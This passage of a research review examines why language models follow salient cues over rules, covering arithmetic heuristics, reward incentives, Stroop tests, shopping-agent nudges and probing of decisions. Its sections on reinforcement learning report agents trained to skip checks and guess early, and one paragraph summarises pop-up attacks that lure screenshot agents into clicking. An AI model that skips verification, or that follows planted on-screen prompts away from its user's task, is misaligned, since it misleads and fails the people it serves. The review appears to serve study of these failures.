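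Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general rule inside a model because it has an exact procedure that works for every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for the model's correct answers.

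Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron added only a little to the correct number's score, but together they put it ahead of the others. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

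To test whether the patterns produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. With no neurons switched off, the prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not explain its mistakes. However, the relevant neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support on the prompts it got wrong.

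In published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest point where the model did arithmetic well, about a sixth of the way through. No general procedure had replaced them by the end of training. This fits the idea that early, narrow solutions leave little error from which to learn a better one, but the experiment did not test whether the heuristics had prevented a general procedure from forming. These are also older models that answered immediately, without written reasoning. They read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in schools hard to apply.

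### What reinforcement learning rewards

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The reward often depends only on the final result. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains a model to judge other agents' work, points out that such a reward is the same whether the model reaches a correct verdict directly or after testing.

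Suppose that acting on the cue succeeds in 95 of 100 tasks and that checking first would prevent the five failures. Acting at once then earns an average reward of 0.95, and checking first earns 1. The rewards differ only on those five tasks, so the agent can learn that checking helps only from them. If the reward also falls with time, and the time spent checking lowers it by more than 0.05 on average, training will favour skipping the check.

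This calculation shows an incentive, but the evidence that real training follows it is less direct. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports a behaviour that became less common when the reward left it out. A voice assistant had learned to call tools before the user finished speaking. After reinforcement learning without a reward for this, the share of early calls on one test fell from 100% to 21%, and restoring the reward brought it back to 61%. Checks might decline in the same way, but here the unrewarded behaviour was acting early, so reinforcement learning made the assistant wait longer.

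Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied agents that look for a hidden object, for instance by lifting cups. When two cups remain, a guess is right half the time, and a correct guess earns the same reward as an answer backed by evidence. Training on the final result with two standard methods reduced accuracy on average. That drop alone does not show that the reward made the models hastier, and on one benchmark they gave 64% to 97% of their answers too early even before this training.

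Reinforcement learning can attach an action to an irrelevant cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems. They added a meaningless tag to the factual questions. When they later put a tag resembling a web-index label on school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. The pointless searches hardly affected accuracy (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without), so rewarding correct answers would do little to discourage them.

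Yang and colleagues varied how reliably another tag, which asked for the answer in a particular format, went with search. On harder maths problems, the tag raised searching by 21.7 points at 100% reliability and 11.7 points at 80%, but had no effect at 70%. The effect also depended on the tag's meaning and on how well the model had learned the tool. Tags that suggested programming had little effect on searching, and no tag had much effect on the use of a code tool that the model had not learned to use well. They ran each condition only once, so the threshold between 70% and 80% is uncertain.

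Penalising unnecessary tool calls removed the effect, but the model that judged necessity had instructions to count double-checking as unnecessary. Such a reward could also train away useful checks, though the experiment did not test this. *RLVP* (2026) recommends combining penalties for specific bad steps with the reward for the result, and warns that penalties alone lead to inaction.

### What the order of learning leaves unexplained

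Simplicity does not account for all of these errors. In *The Riddle Riddle*, 90.8% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick when a literal reading would do, and the trick is not the simpler answer. Frequency in the training text explains these mistakes better. It might also explain why models do worst on constraints such as having to bring the car, if people seldom write down something so obvious, but this is a guess. Testing it properly would require changing the training text and retraining the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports a strong link between the statistics of training data and what models can do, but notes that researchers rarely run such controlled tests at realistic scale because of the cost.

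Gradient starvation explains why a network might never learn a rule, but not why a model that has learned the relevant fact fails to use it. The probes described earlier suggest that this second failure happens with hidden constraints. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, in which the cue and the rule persist together, come closer to explaining this failure, but they don't predict which the model will follow on a given prompt. Training history alone also can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash under one wording and walking under another, since its weights were the same both times.

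## Conflicting, distracting and highlighted input

Three kinds of input are known to increase the influence of a salient cue. Conflicting input contains an item with two features that call for different answers, and the instructions specify which feature to use. Distracting input mixes irrelevant material with the facts needed for the task. Highlighted input makes one option more prominent than the others through a label, a default or its position.

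### Naming the ink

The Stroop task, which dates from the 1930s, asks people to name the ink colour in which a colour word is printed. If "red" appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue", but reading is so automatic that "red" comes to mind first. Psychologists call such conflicting items incongruent, and items congruent when word and ink match. Language models have also had far more training in reading words than in naming colours.

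*Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Stroop task, using pictures of word lists. PNAS Nexus published the study in June 2026. According to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, when the words named colours that differed from their ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy declined later, but fell to 24% at 40 words. TechRadar's *Un test psychologique classique met ChatGPT en échec* reports 22% for GPT-4o and 76% for Claude at 20 words, and about 95% for people, even in tests that last up to an hour.

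Lists that mixed congruent and incongruent words were harder still, and accuracy on the incongruent words dropped to nearly zero. (Some news reports give 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude at 40 words, figures that probably come from these mixed lists.)

Both models were old by the time the study appeared. The researchers had run a smaller follow-up in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and TechRadar says these models did only slightly better. The exception was GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode, which could write and run a program that solved the task perfectly. Interviewed for *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), Patel calls this avoiding the task, much as a person might blur their vision to avoid reading the words. That objection is fair if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses reading, but it matters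 less if the aim is just to have the colours named correctly.

### Poor vision or a lost place

Patel told Dolan that accuracy was nearly perfect when the lists contained strings of the letter X instead of words, so the models could evidently see coloured print and probably failed the long lists for another reason. The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, also reports excellent accuracy on congruent lists of every length, but these are a much weaker control because a model could score 100% by reading the words and ignoring the ink.

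The models seem to have gone back to reading the words rather than lost their place in the list. Their accuracy at reading the words stayed near-perfect as the lists grew, which shows that they could work through a long list in order. They could still have lost track of which colour belonged to which word, but then they should have given colours from elsewhere in the list, and Dolan reports that they gave the words instead. The near-zero scores on mixed lists also point to reading, since a model that had lost its place and guessed would sometimes be right.

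Neither explanation accounts for the result alone, and the effect of length still needs explaining. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Transmission* that language models fail at reasoning over large parts of their input because they have a limited capacity to pass information accurately from one part to another. They propose this as a general account, not to explain the Stroop results. A capacity limit alone should make long lists of coloured X's as hard as long lists of words. But it could weaken the colour information enough that the model reads the word instead of naming its colour, and then both length and the tendency to read would be needed to explain the fall.

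*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version of the Stroop task, in which a written colour label replaced the ink, so misreading an image could not cause errors. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on congruent items to 55.5% on incongruent ones. The accuracy of people who had done the original task fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%, even though they responded under time pressure and the models did not. On incongruent items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, which accounts for about 84% of their errors on those items, while people did so 4.2% of the time. But 51 of the 54 models answered without written reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason first.

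*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) also found interference without colour, using text prompts in which a word's assigned meaning competed with its usual one. The interference appeared in all 11 model settings tested.

Telling a model to ignore the written word does not reliably work. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) first showed models a single word and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" Most models answered with the colour that the word named, though some of those answers were defensible because the question is ambiguous. But when one model was told to ignore the written word and answer only with the ink colour, it was right 31.1% of the time, which was worse than with the shorter question. The paper suggests that mentioning the word in the instruction may have drawn the model towards it.

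### Does a larger model resist better?

Patel and colleagues attribute the failure to the design of transformers, which they say lack a mechanism for enforcing one goal over a competing response. Two larger studies of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, suggest that the failure is less uniform.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, tested 108 such models on 2,220 trials. They used the Stroop task and the flanker task, in which a model must identify the central letter or number in a row and ignore its neighbours. Each question had two possible answers. The models were more accurate on congruent trials in all three standard tasks, with t-values of 9.0 for Stroop and 16.9 and 17.9 for the two flanker versions. (A t-value shows how clearly a difference stands out from the variation between models, but not how large it is.) These averages combine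 three groups of models: those that were guessing, those that the conflict misled, and those that were almost always right.

GPT-4o belonged to the last group. Although it got only 15% of a 40-word list right, it could therefore resolve a single conflict when given two answers to choose from. It still made errors on a harder version in which the answer options were also coloured words. To answer "blue", for instance, it had to pick the option that read "blue", whatever colour it was printed in.

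*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on conflicts in realistic photographs. One picture showed a tennis racket with the word "skateboard" written over it, and another showed a giraffe in the ocean, with a question about where giraffes naturally live. Larger models generally resolved conflicts better. On the hardest incongruent items, however, which offered two choices, smaller models scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing, while larger models scored below it. A score below chance means that something is steering the model to the wrong answer. The smaller models may not have understood the items well enough for the cue to mislead them. Cue-following can therefore increase as models become more able, before further gains in ability reduce it.

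There is also some evidence that models adjust to conflict. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 models on sequences of Stroop items, and 12 did better on an incongruent item when the previous item was also incongruent. People show the same pattern, which psychologists take as a sign that conflict makes people exert more control on the next item. The cause could be simpler in models, since the earlier incongruent item may serve as a worked example of what the instruction means.

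These results fit better with the view that transformers have a limited ability to resolve such conflicts, which breaks down over long inputs, than with the claim that they have none. Whether a different architecture is needed remains open. Patel himself told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, though he expects the improvement to be specific to the task.

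### Material that has nothing to do with the task

The distracting neighbours in a flanker task are separate from the item the model has to judge, unlike the word in a Stroop task. In the text version by Hou and colleagues, conflicting neighbours raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for people, but the difference was uncertain enough that both could be equally affected. The same models' error rate rose by 37.1 points in the Stroop task. Models seem much better at ignoring a separate symbol than at ignoring the meaning of the word they are asked about.

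Irrelevant material can do more harm when it looks useful for the task. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a single irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of the models of the time fell sharply. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped here, unlike in the ink-colour experiment. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used subtler additions. In one problem, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis count too, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems dropped by up to 65%.

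When a school math problem gives a number and then sets some of the items apart, the solution is usually to subtract. In the kiwi error, the habit of subtracting competes with the actual question, which asks only how many kiwis there are. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest only.

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a detail is irrelevant, but also more opportunity to use it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial counting questions padded with distracting detail. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model has to count the fruit. The answer is two. The Claude models tested became more distracted as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors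 but were more inclined to apply the solution to a familiar problem when the question resembled it.

Wu and colleagues' tests with impossible requests suggest that the problem persisted in 2026, but each request also contained a hidden constraint, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distraction.

An agent that works from screenshots may be able to click on what distracts it. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) placed pop-ups on the screen during ordinary computer tasks, and the agents clicked them in 86% of cases on average. Asking the agents to ignore pop-ups did little to stop this. These pop-ups were designed to attract clicks, so the figure overstates the risk from a normal web page. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used more ordinary distractions, including pop-up boxes and product recommendations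 that were not meant to deceive the agent. Even the strongest models of that time were liable to leave the user's task for them. A pop-up button is a possible next step for the agent, whereas the user's goal is usually a line of text much further back in its context. Both studies predate the current agents, so the rates may have changed a great deal.

### Labels, defaults and order

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing any options. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a decision task from research on people and compared language models with the human results. The experiments used four kinds of nudge: a default, a suggestion, highlighted information, and nudges computed from a mathematical model of how people choose when thinking is costly. The models responded far more strongly than people did, including to weak cues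 that moved people slightly.

Some nudges raised the models' payoffs and others lowered them. This is expected if a model follows the cue without testing it, because the result then depends on whoever placed the cue. Written reasoning did not reliably make the choices more stable. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computation.

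*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports online shopping experiments in which agents built on 17 models compared two products and put one in the cart. The researchers altered the pages before the agent saw them, and in some trials added one line under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" They used 50 pairs of products and ten such lines, and each line appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same material.

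The table shows how much each feature changed the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points. In the last column, the two products had the same rating and price, a condition the people did not face.

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
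| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| o4 Mini | +11.1 | +81.2 | +12.4 | +8.5 | +38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.2 | +64.7 | +30.2 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their results for nudges support this only on average. When ratings and prices differed, the nudge moved nine of the 17 models less than it moved people. The average effect across all 17 was still larger than the effect on people, at 14.8 points compared with 9.9, because the other eight moved by 13 to 37 points. The human figures are also rough because there were only 30 participants, and of the four effects on people, only the nudge effect was statistically significant.

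When ratings and prices were equal, the average effect of a nudge on the models more than doubled, to 32.3 points, evidently because no better rating or lower price was offsetting it. The larger effect is not a sign of worse judgment, since choosing the best seller is harmless when two products are otherwise alike. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the more effective lines, is a good reason to choose a product. The most effective line was that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick in the category, and that might well sway a sensible shopper too.

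GPT-4.1 Nano is a clearer example of a cue determining an agent's choice. It was 88.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it opened that product's tab first, although the order has no bearing on which product is better. The product's rating and price made hardly any difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 percentage points less likely to choose the product it saw first. Like all the agents in the experiment, both had to write out their thoughts before each action.

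In a separate test, the researchers varied the size of the differences. Small differences often had an effect, yet even a product that cost twice as much as its rival lost only a modest share of choices. The agents seem to have responded more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. In the car-wash sweeps, by contrast, the score changed with the distance.

Agents responded strongly to stated user preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the effect of nudges almost vanished. When told that the user highly valued such recommendations, the agents followed the nudge nearly every time and largely disregarded price and rating. The researchers compare these preferences to switches. This behavior looks much more like gating than the car-wash results do, perhaps because the prompt stated the preference and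 named the cue it applied to. It also has a drawback, since a user who values expert advice probably still cares about the price.

All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier. The effects varied so much between models, even those from the same company, that the results do not reliably predict how any particular newer model would shop.

### What an attention weight can tell

Transformers have a component called attention, and its weights are easy to extract and display. However, a large weight on the word "red" does not prove that the model "paid attention" to the wrong thing, or that this explains all these results.

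Attention moves information between tokens. At each step, a small unit called an attention head gives every token it can draw on a score s, which depends on how well that token matches what the head is looking for. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average a second set of numbers, the tokens' values, which hold the information to be passed on:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j)

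output = sum of (weight of token i × value of token i)

A token's effect on the answer depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose that in a text Stroop item, an attention head gives the word "red" a weight of 0.8 and the colour label "blue" a weight of 0.2. If the word's value vector would raise the log-odds of answering "red" by 0.5 at full weight, it contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the label's value vector would raise the log-odds of "blue" by 4 at full weight, it contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The head favours "blue" overall, even though a plot of its attention weights would show most of the weight on "red".

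A real model has many heads in each layer, and their outputs can reinforce one another or cancel out. After the first few layers, a token's position also holds information gathered from other tokens, so a head that gives high weight to the position of "red" may be using information about the label. A high weight shows that the head drew on that position. To show that the word caused the answer, researchers have to change the word, or interfere with the information it passes on, and see whether the answer changes.

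Patel told Dolan that the Stroop failures occur because attention can impose only a "soft" constraint on reading. Under the formula, no weight is ever exactly zero, but a token whose score is 10 below another's gets only about 1/22,000 of the other's weight, which in practice excludes it. Soft weights can therefore act like a hard gate if training makes the scores differ enough. Why they don't do so on long incongruent lists depends on what the model learned, which can't be determined from accuracy scores.

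Hu used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into simpler features, to find a group of features in InternVL 3.5 4B whose activity varied with conflict. Removing the group significantly increased Stroop errors but hardly affected performance on congruent items, which suggests that these features help keep the model from responding to the word.

Even intervening on an attention head supports only a limited claim about its role. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested such claims and found that four kinds of evidence do not always occur together: whether the model needs the head, whether researchers can read the relevant information from it, whether restoring its activity repairs the answer to the same prompt, and whether that activity has the same effect in a different prompt. A head could therefore be necessary for naming the ink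 color in one picture without encoding a general instruction to ignore words.

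## When the decision forms, and why a known fact fails to change it

An accuracy score measures only a model's final choices, so it can't show whether a choice was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning, or whether the network encoded the fact that should have ruled that choice out. Researchers test for both by reading and altering the numbers inside the network. This requires access to the network's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer.

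### Reading, pushing and replacing activations

Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations per token at each layer.

A linear probe reads activations. Researchers run the model on many prompts, save the activations at one layer and one token, and label each set with what the model went on to do, such as whether it called a tool. They then fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. With x for the activations and w for the weights:

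probability of a tool call = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x))

Researchers test the probe on prompts held out from fitting and often report the result as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ended in a tool call than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain something that predicts whether a tool call follows, but not what it is or whether the model uses it.

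Activation steering pushes activations in a chosen direction. Researchers average the activations over prompts where the model did one thing, average them again over prompts where it did the other, and subtract. The difference is a direction v, which they add while the model runs on a new prompt:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the behaviour changes as expected, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction does not change it, then the direction affects the behaviour. But a strong push can create a state that the model would never reach by itself. An α of 1 covers the distance between the two averages, and the experiments below use values as high as 30.

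In activation patching, researchers run the model on a donor prompt and save its activations at one layer and token, then run it on a recipient prompt and overwrite the activations at the same layer with the saved ones. If the answer changes, the activations there carry something that affects it. Replacing all the numbers for a token copies everything the donor's activations contained, so it doesn't identify which part mattered. If the answer stays the same, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or token.

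### Tool calls that a probe can predict

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked if reasoning models have already decided whether to call a tool by the time they start reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and one built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each prompt contains a user's request and usually some tools, which may not suit the request. Probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the model's final choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

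The choice became harder to predict about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but was almost perfectly predictable by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the choice.

Some of the early signal may come from the prompts. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and the BFCL set combines a collection where the tools don't fit the request with one where they do. A classifier given only the words of the prompt might also predict many of the choices. The paper's main results don't include such a classifier for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects a decision.

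The researchers next steered each model towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new prompts for each direction. The table shows the share of choices that flipped at the highest steering strength, with reasoning switched on.

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
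| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 7% to 79%. An unrelated direction of similar size, taken from a true-or-false task, flipped no choices, so the effect is specific to the tool-call direction.

It is less clear that the model's state before reasoning settles the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from that state but applied it throughout the prompt and the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the same pushes flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's choices (18% to 29%). If the model had fixed its choice in advance, reasoning shouldn't have made the choice easier to flip. More likely, the pushes influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it, which then influenced the choice.

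In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it cannot play the song. The model, when steered, writes in its reasoning that the tool only adjusts the volume, then concludes that the right action is to set the volume to 100.

Two language models classified how steering changed the reasoning. They agreed on 161 cases in which steering had induced a tool call. In 156 of these, the reasoning either invented support for the call or acknowledged a constraint and dismissed it on weak grounds. Some invention is probably unavoidable, because a tool call needs parameter values and a model steered into a call without them has to make them up. When steering prevented a call, the judges found long deliberation or wavering between actions in 61 of 88 cases. For example, the model had a suitable tool for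 finding a unisex salon in Pleasanton, but it kept reconsidering whether the city name needed a state and finally asked the user for more information.

### The car-wash question, read from inside

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) looked for an early decision on the car-wash question itself. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses to a 100-metre version. Jo used an activation oracle rather than a probe. The oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For 22 of the responses, Jo gave it activations from several points and asked, "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

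Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, such as philosophy and recipes, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo suggests that "walk" is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it at a late stage.

That is possible, but the six driving responses don't fit this interpretation well. The oracle is meant to read the coming answer, yet it read "walk" at the point where the model was about to recommend driving. The oracle is also a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always answers "walk" to this question. If the activations conveyed only the question, the oracle might have answered it itself. Jo found that copying from nearby words could not explain the results, but that check doesn't rule out the oracle answering the question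 itself.

The method is also sensitive to wording. As a control, Jo tested the oracle on activations from the recommendation itself in the 16 responses that recommended walking. The oracle answered correctly 11 times when the question offered "walk or drive", but only twice when it was "What answer is this model going to give?" "Walk" readings in these responses rose from 6 of 16 at the start to 10 of 16 just before the recommendation, a difference that could easily be chance. Jo calls the activation results preliminary, and they don't establish that the model committed to an answer before it reasoned.

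### A decision that forms during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found almost no early decision in the same model, Qwen3-8B, when it followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Probes applied before the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.664, while a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.631, a difference well within the uncertainty. Probes applied after the reasoning reached 0.976.

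The later figure is harder to interpret, because by then the reasoning may have stated the decision, and a probe can pick up text the model has just written. The early figure, 0.664, is more informative. The text-only comparison shows that the wording of the conversation accounts for nearly all of it. Without that comparison, it might have looked like evidence of a weak early decision.

Training can move the decision earlier. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned another version of the model to state its decision immediately, without reasoning. Probes at the end of the prompt then scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. This version also made better decisions, but it produced no reasoning to inspect.

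How early the decision forms also depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* probed five small models before they reasoned and found that the early signal was strongest where reasoning helped least. A model can't have an answer ready beforehand if it needs the reasoning to work it out. AUROC ranged from 0.988 to 1.000 on spotting anachronisms, where written reasoning added little on average, and from 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction, where it helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, answered 65.4% of the deduction questions correctly without reasoning and 89.6% with it.

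This partly reconciles the results. A model may need little written reasoning to recognise that an available tool fits a request, but it seems to need more to judge whether a conversation needs an interruption. An everyday question with a tempting answer is probably closer to the tool calls, because a model can answer "walk" without working anything out.

Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the decision, and found a real but modest effect. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose to speak nearly every time, and any disruption pushed its decisions towards speaking, so the simple cut overstated the effect of the content. When the researchers kept the first half of the real reasoning, the decisions moved back towards those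 made with the full text.

### Where the preference settles

Most of these experiments test a few points in the reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the model's preferred move from start to finish. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They interrupted each reasoning trace at up to 80 points and forced the model to choose left, right, up or down. They measured its preference at each point by the probabilities of the four moves.

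The commitment point is the earliest measured point after which the preferred move never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace. The preference switched six times on average before that point, and the model typically wrote about another 500 tokens after it. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text itself settled on a move, and the measured preference had settled earlier in all but one.

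Before any reasoning, the model gave the move it later chose an average probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. It seems to have started with a general bias towards moving right, which the reasoning had to overcome whenever another move was better.

The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, and it may not mark anything special, since any preference that changes a few times must have a last change. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference switched again in 8.9% of cases. The chance of a switch at the next measured point declined steadily, from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last.

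According to Jo, Scalena and colleagues (2026) found a sharper commitment boundary inside reasoning chains, after which further steps no longer affect the answer. Okcu and colleagues cite the same work as further evidence that a model can settle on an answer long before it stops writing, but in their own data the preference settles gradually. Models may commit abruptly in some tasks and gradually in others.

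### The belief-action gap

An agent may make a poor move in the grid because it has mistaken its position, or because it has identified its position correctly but not acted on it. Okcu and colleagues distinguish these causes by measuring regret, the value an agent loses by not making the best move.

Let V(s, a) be the value to the agent of the state it reaches by taking action a in state s. The agent may be unsure which state it is in, so each average below weights the possible states by the probability the agent assigns to each.

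regret = R + I

R = (highest average V that any one action achieves) − (average V of the action taken)

I = (average of the best V in each state) − (highest average V that any one action achieves)

R is the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the action that the agent's own beliefs favour. I is the value of perfect information, the loss from not knowing the state for certain.

Suppose an agent puts a 60% probability on being in cell A and 40% on being in cell B.

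| Action | Value in cell A | Value in cell B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Up | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An agent that knew which cell it was in could always get 10. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is go up, for an average of 7, so I is 3. If it goes right instead, it averages 4, so R is also 3 and the total regret is 6. A map would have prevented the 3-point loss in I, but the agent lost the 3 points in R despite having the information it needed.

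The researchers couldn't observe the agent's beliefs or values directly, so they estimated both. They used probes for position, key and door to estimate its beliefs, and inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would make the agent's observed choices likely, to estimate its values. They then compared moves the agent was forced to make immediately after the prompt with moves it made after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

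| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs had become vaguer. In states not seen in training, the position probe's top guess was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. This suggests that reasoning improved how the agent used its information more than it improved the information itself.

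The size of the improvement is doubtful, though. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, and 45.2% afterwards. A move that the value estimate fails to predict is likely to look like a failure to act on beliefs, so R may have fallen partly because the estimate improved. Vaguer beliefs can also lower R, because averaging over many possible positions makes the estimated values of the four moves more similar. R fell by a similar proportion when the researchers kept only decisions where every probe was right, but beliefs also became vaguer in those decisions.

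The same experiments also offer more direct evidence that the agent had information it did not use. In a separate four-room grid, a value model built on the agent's activations predicted the agent's own moves with 45.4% accuracy. When trained on the best moves instead, it reached 96.0%. The activations evidently contained enough information to rank the moves well, although consistent moves are also easier to predict than erratic ones.

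In three decisions, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about those positions, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases closely resemble the hidden-constraint failures, except that the wall was plainly drawn in the prompt. But there are only three cases, and the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only when asked.

A larger set of measurements tracked the agent's reports as it reasoned. Its preferred move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in whether any of six basic reports about the grid was correct. The agent switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 of the 682 changes, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of those 161. Its preference therefore often changed without any visible change in the facts it could report.

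### The constraint or the wording?

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li et al.) reports that trained probes could distinguish prompts with a hidden constraint from paired prompts without it, in both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. The paper concludes that the models know the constraint but do not use it in the decision.

But removing a constraint means rewriting the prompt. If many of the rewritten prompts contain similar phrases, such as an assurance that somebody has already taken care of something, a probe could learn to recognise those phrases. Li and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario together when they divided the data for training and testing, so the probe could not succeed by memorising scenarios, but it could still use phrases that recur across them. A text-only classifier, like the one Mendi and Bent used, would show how well the wording alone distinguishes prompts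 with the constraint from those without it, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

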